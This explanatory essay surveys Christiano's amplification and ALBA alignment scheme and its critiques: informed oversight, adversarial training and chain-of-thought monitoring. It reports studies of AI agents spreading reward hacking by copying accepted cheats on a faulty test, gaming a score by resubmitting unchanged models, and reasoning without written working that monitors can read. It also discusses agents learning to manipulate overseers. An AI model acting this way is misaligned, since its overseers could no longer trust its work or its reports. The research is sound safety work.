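In his earlier critique of ALBA, Armstrong had argued that "aligned" has no meaning apart from capacity. In 2018 he restated the objection in terms of tasks and options. A spam filter is aligned with its users as long as it can't influence who sends or receives messages. It is feasible to check that the next agent handles the same tasks safely with the same options, but the scheme gives that agent new tasks and options, which the check does not cover.

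Christiano replied to the earlier version that "aligned at capacity *c*" meant an agent that tries, with competence *c*, to do what people want on every input, not just one that behaves well in everyday situations. If such an agent chose goals for a successor that were clearly against human interests, it would already have failed to try to do what people want. He acknowledged that his abstractions might not make sense, and called this "a likely place for my entire approach to break down".

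In September 2018, after further discussion, Armstrong reported a more exact definition that Christiano had confirmed. Under this definition, an aligned agent takes no unaligned actions, and it judges a more capable agent's decisions in a way that preserves both that agent's alignment and its ability to preserve alignment in later agents. Armstrong accepted that this property passes from each agent to the next, but found it far less intuitive than niceness. H would have to ensure that the first agent behaves well and also that its judgment of its successors, and their judgment of theirs, stays sound. He suspected that any particular definition would probably fail to pass from one agent to the next, already contain a complete account of human values, or be too narrow to guarantee good results.

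By this definition, a benign overseer isn't enough, because an incompetent one might approve a malign successor. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises this problem for plans to automate alignment research, arguing that AI agents with no intention of sabotage could still produce a catastrophically misleading assessment of whether the next generation is safe.

Armstrong also described how amplification could create the optimisation pressure that Christiano wanted to avoid. Suppose H runs several copies of an agent on a problem and, to save time, stops as soon as one produces a plan that H likes. Training on the results favours whatever wins H's approval fastest, and after a few rounds the agents may become expert at manipulating H. H depends on them for summaries and predictions, so a bias they all share could steer H's decisions without any conspiracy, even if every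 statement they made were true.

Wei Dai replied that the main article behind Armstrong's critique left out corrigibility, which Christiano uses to mean trying to help the user and keep the user in control. Each agent would learn this attitude from H instead of a list of values. A small error in learning it might do less damage than a small error in values, because a slightly imperfect helper may still accept correction, which an agent with slightly wrong values has a motive to resist. Dai warned that the advantage "may well be a mirage", since corrigibility might prove as hard to learn as values on closer examination.

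### Whether anyone can prove it

Jessica Taylor doubted that researchers could analyse the scheme formally. In *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda*, she argued that any proof about amplification would need a model of humans as reasoners with limited computing power. Nobody had a model under which the scheme would work, and showing that real humans fit one would be a further challenge. She also saw a mismatch between ALBA, which aligns systems that learn, and H's hour of thinking, which is deliberation. Until someone filled these gaps, the case would rest on claims that amplification and the other parts might plausibly work, and she thought such claims gave researchers little to build on.

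Christiano was more optimistic about theory. He thought researchers could analyse amplification using notions such as optimisation power, without a detailed model of limited reasoners. He aimed for an argument from plausible empirical assumptions, with very good evidence for each, and did not expect a formal proof. When a commenter asked how he could ever be confident that a method of deliberation matched ideal human reasoning, he answered that the method only had to make the system smarter without introducing bad optimisation. The commenter doubted that this was easier to establish, because an AI that can't work out what its users would want on reflection may be incompetent in other ways too.

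This reply concedes a good deal to Taylor, since an argument built on empirical assumptions is only as strong as the experiments behind them.

### Cheating among copies of one model

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with 20,111 agents, on what happens when AI agents can see one another's work. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer. The instructions prohibited writing code to fit particular test inputs and required agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task as specified. An honest agent either submitted correct code that failed the faulty test or reported the fault. A cheating agent wrote code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

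Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of each member's code, which was automatically labeled "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. An AI reviewer did not stop the spread. It approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record cheated too.

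In networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the unlabelled code of six neighbours, Vaid planted one that always cheated. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2%. The cheating did not carry over to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

Like Christiano's amplified system, these teams consist of many copies of one model that read and build on one another's output. The model's weights never changed, so the difference in behaviour came from how Vaid combined the agents and what they saw. But the teams had no H to divide the problem into parts, and their members all worked on the same problem. The faulty test also rewarded cheating, so Christiano could call it one of the specific pressures he meant to avoid. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test.

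ALBA sends each question to a fresh agent, which might also limit the spread. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to a new problem in the same conversation, and 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

The results matter most for voting. If three agents each cheat 7% of the time, independently, a majority cheats about 1.4% of the time. If two of them first see the third's accepted cheat and follow it 94% of the time, a cheat by the third almost always produces a cheating majority, and the vote fails about 7% of the time, as often as a single agent would. Christiano's procedure has the agents talk before they vote, which could spread a bad idea in this way.

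Warnings from teammates can also help. When one of six teammates had cheated and no label showed whether the code was accepted, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That number fell to 12 after one honest warning in the team chat, and to 2 after two warnings. In another experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, but 82% cheated if the record already showed the cheat as accepted. A group that votes in Christiano's way would therefore do better to hear objections before it accepts anything.

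Results differed widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. It did far better than gpt-5.6-luna, but 84 trials without a failure are statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3.5%. In the earlier example, voting could offset a thousand calls only if the agent failed less than once in three million.

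## Whether training keeps an agent benign: reward learning, informed oversight and adversarial training

The premise that training with a benign overseer produces a benign agent combines the claims that the overseer's rewards are right for the actions the agent takes and that the agent stays benign on inputs it never met in training. Either claim can fail without the other. The reward is wrong if H doesn't check the tap before rewarding the landlord's agent for closing a request. Even if H inspects every tap and rewards the agent correctly, the agent is malign if it forges completion forms when the first request in Hungarian arrives.

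Christiano's 2017 essay names two requirements, reward learning and robustness, but says little about how to meet them. It mentions adversarial training only as an example of what robustness might require. Informed oversight, which Christiano came to regard as essential, comes from companion posts. In the AXRP podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler credits Christiano with dividing the whole alignment problem in much the same way, into the difficulty of oversight and the need to avoid catastrophes.

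### Why a more capable overseer may still give the wrong reward

ALBA's case for the reward is its oversight lemma, which has four steps:

1. The overseer is more capable than the agent, because designers throttle the agent.
2. The overseer can therefore judge the agent's actions at least as well as the agent can.
3. Training leads the agent to choose actions that it expects the overseer to rate highly.
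4. If the agent could tell that an action would harm its users, the overseer could tell too and would rate it low, so the agent avoids it.

Christiano saw two ways this could fail. One is that an overseer that is more capable overall can still miss something the agent thought of. Suppose the landlord's agent discovers that shutting a valve in the flat above stops the drip. H knows far more about plumbing, but sees a dry tap and has no reason to think about the neighbours' water.

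The other problem is selection, because the harder an agent searches for a high rating from H, the more its choice reflects H's errors. Suppose one in every 10,000 candidate actions is harmful but looks excellent to H. An agent that picks a candidate at random will hardly ever choose such an action. An agent that considers 10,000 candidates and takes the one H would rate highest has a 63% chance of finding at least one, and with 50,000 candidates the chance is above 99%, even though H's accuracy hasn't changed.

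An agent can exploit its overseer without intending to. *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* points out that when an overseer supplies the feedback, exploiting the overseer is part of the training objective, and the "adversary" may be just the algorithm that adjusts the agent's weights. One commenter on Christiano's work worried about an agent whose thoughts have nothing to do with its overseer but happen to trigger a flaw in the overseer's judgment. Training would reinforce those thoughts because they score well, and an overseer looking for hostile intent would find none. Another researcher replied that training changes an agent gradually, so an amplified earlier version could inspect the changes and return to the point before the flaw took hold. The commenter doubted that future training methods would always be so gradual.

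Scott Emmons describes a formal version of the problem in AXRP's *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (2024). (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on a reward derived from people's judgments.) His definition requires that the human overestimates how well things went, and that the human's belief about the outcome is more favourable than it would be under the best policy. If the best possible agent fixes 75% of taps and H believes 75%, neither condition holds. If training produces an agent that fixes 60% while H believes 90%, both hold. The definition is useful for an agent that acts on the world and may never make a statement, because it doesn't mention lying.

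Christiano thought a reward that captures people's preferences as far as the agent can tell might be just as good as one that captures everything they value. Under such a reward, if two outcomes have the same expected reward, the agent can't predict which one people would prefer. H's reward fails this test in the valve example because it treats both dry taps alike, even though the agent knows that one of them also means no water in the flat upstairs.

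### Informed oversight

To meet that standard, the overseer has to know whatever the agent knows about how good an action is. Christiano called this informed oversight, and one of his examples was an agent asked to produce original art. Even if H is the better judge of painting, H may be unable to tell an original from a copy of an obscure picture that only the agent has seen. If the agent consulted an external store of images, H can check what it looked at. But if the agent memorised the picture during training, the information is somewhere in its weights, and H would need new techniques to extract it.

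*Informed oversight*, a wiki entry on the problem, reduces it to an example with strings of symbols. The agent should output a random string, but must not compute it by applying a function O to the digits 111 followed by a random x. Suppose O is impossible to run backwards and x is 40 bits long. The agent can break the rule by using O once. An overseer with a thousand times the agent's computing power can try a thousand of the roughly one trillion values of x, so its chance of catching the agent is about one in a billion. Greater capability helps the overseer little here, but if it could see x, it could immediately tell whether the agent had broken the rule.

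The entry describes two possible remedies. The overseer could watch the agent's thought process, but would then need to understand how that particular agent thinks. Or the overseer could reward the agent for producing its string in a provably random way, which works for this puzzle but does not seem to extend to very different problems.

The same commenter asked why H couldn't give a low rating to any action H doesn't understand. Christiano answered that this would make the agent uncompetitive. Some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover, and an agent barred from taking them will lose to agents that are allowed to. Amplification might eventually let H understand these actions, but by then the agent would have found more sophisticated ones that H couldn't follow. The commenter also suggested having the agent submit an explanation with each action. Christiano objected that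 this rewards the agent for convincing H, and nobody had an argument that an agent trained to convince would also be truthful.

Christiano traced the gap to training, which adjusts the agent's weights over a vast number of examples and stores in them whatever regularities help it earn reward. H can study the same data, but Christiano saw no guarantee that H's explicit reasoning would recover everything the agent had learned. This is a problem because the oversight lemma requires an overseer that knows everything the agent knows, while amplification, as the 2017 essay describes it, is only meant to produce an overseer that makes better decisions overall.

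### What written reasoning offers an overseer

Many language models now write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they act, which gives human and AI overseers a form of insight that Christiano did not have in 2017. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended checking this reasoning for an intent to misbehave, but warned that some misbehaviour would go unnoticed and that the opportunity to monitor reasoning this way might be fragile.

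It has since become less reliable. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that several properties that make models open to monitoring are weakening. One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing out its working. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems that earlier models had solved would take about 6 minutes. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report by Jordan Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), reports that some of these properties are weakening faster than the institute had anticipated.

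This matters for the reward because an overseer that reads the agent's working can rate an action with some knowledge of why the agent chose it. If the agent can do 40 minutes' worth of reasoning without writing it down, the overseer may again have only the action to judge, as in the painting example. The test shows that models can reason this way on mathematics when they have to. It doesn't measure how often they leave out something an overseer needs in ordinary work.

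### X and only X

Yudkowsky illustrated the difficulty with an example in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. Suppose X is "write a program that solves a Rubik's Cube". X is easy to reward, because anyone can check it by running the program and counting its moves. But the program might also use the computer's memory to send out mobile phone signals, which Yudkowsky called Y. People want a program optimised for X and only X, and they can't write a simple reward for the absence of every possible Y. He expected this to give an advantage to careless developers, who can train on X and stop there. He thought that dealing with this and other difficulties of the same class might plausibly take a careful team two extra years.

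Yudkowsky argued that exact imitation of a trustworthy human would avoid the problem, because the imitation's output would have only the properties that the human's has. He found this the most interesting idea in Christiano's work. But the protection depends on how an inexact imitation differs from the human. A copy of Christiano that was slightly less intelligent but otherwise exactly like him would probably be safe, while a copy that merely passed for human in conversation would give no assurance about any property that a human can't detect.

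Christiano agreed about perfect imitation but thought it implausible, and said his approach did not rely on it. He also corrected the description of the problem. In his view, training optimises the agent only for X, but this is liable to produce an agent that itself optimises for Y.

His answer has two parts, matching the two halves of the training premise. The first is informed oversight, which should allow a smarter overseer to recognise that an action was chosen partly for Y. He suggested that the agent might share its weights with a second agent that generates explanations, so that each can use the information the other has. The second is to find situations where the agent is especially likely to do harm, prove that there are none, or understand its internals well enough to see why it won't do harm. He called both problems hard but saw no reason yet to be very pessimistic about either.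 In *Prize for probable problems*, he invited critics to attack his approach and listed ways it might fail, including the possibilities that informed oversight is impossible and that nobody can ensure safety in the worst case.

### Searching for inputs that make the agent misbehave

Even perfect rewards shape behaviour only on the inputs that come up in training. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* explains that making acceptable behaviour part of the training objective guarantees it only on average, on inputs like those in training, and that the guarantee is lost once the inputs change. An agent that plans internally may also have acquired an objective that differs from the one in its reward, a problem known as inner alignment. The two objectives can lead to the same actions throughout training and different actions afterwards.

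Adversarial training attacks this problem by changing which inputs the agent meets:

1. Train the agent on ordinary inputs.
2. Let an adversary, human or machine, search for an input on which the agent behaves badly.
3. Have the overseer confirm that the behaviour is unacceptable.
4. Add the input to the training set and train again, until the adversary finds nothing more.

An unsuccessful search would prove that there are no bad inputs only if the adversary were certain to find any that existed, and no real adversary comes close to that. In February 2018 Christiano gave the example of an agent whose *N*th failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to find. A year of searching would turn up 24 failures, and a thousand years only 34, but the agent would still meet others in the world, which is far more complex than any training procedure. The loop also depends on informed oversight at its third step, since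 the adversary may produce a bad action without the overseer seeing what is wrong with it.

Christiano was hopeful because robust training has to remove only malign failures, which take skill. An agent acquires skill only in the parts that training exercises, so he argued that whatever part would do the harm must already be active on training inputs, where it happens to behave well. Researchers who could look inside the agent might find that part and then construct inputs that make it misbehave. He warned that this argument was "extremely subtle" and easy to get wrong. Another possibility was formal verification, a mathematical proof covering every input, but this needs a precise specification of bad behaviour, and alignment is difficult largely because nobody can write one. A commenter found it plausible that an adversary with enough information could catch every failure, but thought it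 would be very hard for anyone to know that it had.

An early experiment shows both the promise of adversarial training and the difficulty of measuring its effect. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) built a filter for a program that continues short stories. The filter had to reject any continuation in which a character is injured, and letting one through counted as a catastrophe. Contractors first wrote passages that contained an injury but got past the filter. The language model GPT-3 then paraphrased these passages. Finally, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the filter and suggested replacements. The researchers retrained the filter after each round.

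Before this training, contractors needed 13 minutes on average to find a failure with the tool and 20 without it. Afterwards they needed 26 and 44. They still found failures, but milder ones, with more implied injuries and fewer explicit ones. On ordinary passages, the original and final filters each missed 2 injuries out of 2,447, so a random sample could not have revealed the improvement. Even a much larger sample would be too small to verify the reliability Christiano's loop needs. To show with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than once in three million inputs, testers would have to see about nine million in a row without a failure.

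For this reason, the time an attacker needs is often a more informative measure than a failure rate, and it is close to what Christiano proposed. AISI now applies this measure to the leading commercial models. Its testers look for a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules. According to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government announcement of December 2025, the time they needed rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. Ziegler's team had doubled the time attackers needed, although on a different task. AISI's testers still found some way past the safeguards of every system. A jailbroken model is also obeying a user with bad intentions, so the measure covers only some of the failures that would make an agent malign.

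### Automating the search for better training

AI agents can now do much of the work of finding a training method. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents up to 48 hours to reduce one failure, such as deception, sycophancy or compliance with jailbreaks, in a small open model. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and received a score.

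The score for each test was the share of the gap to perfection that the method closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.7 has closed a quarter of the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean over three to five tests. That mean falls to zero if a method brings no improvement on even one test, so a method couldn't win by doing very well on a single one.

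For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents optimised for only one test, the result did not generalise. The best methods also beat the best proposals from 28 experienced researchers on all seven failures the researchers worked on, though the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

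In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour. The released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

These results bear mainly on robustness, since the improvements extended to inputs outside the tests that produced them. They are encouraging for failures that someone has already described and measured, though much of the problem can remain even there. On sycophancy, Chen and colleagues report that the full system closed 23% and 29% of the gap in two comparisons. They also point out that rare or unknown failures have no test to optimise against, and those failures matter most for a guarantee covering every input.

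Chen and colleagues also confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of the 39, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score through random variation. This is the simplest form of the selection effect that undermines the oversight lemma. Honest search produces the same effect, and Chen and colleagues caution that their best result is the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores, so it probably overstates how well the method works.
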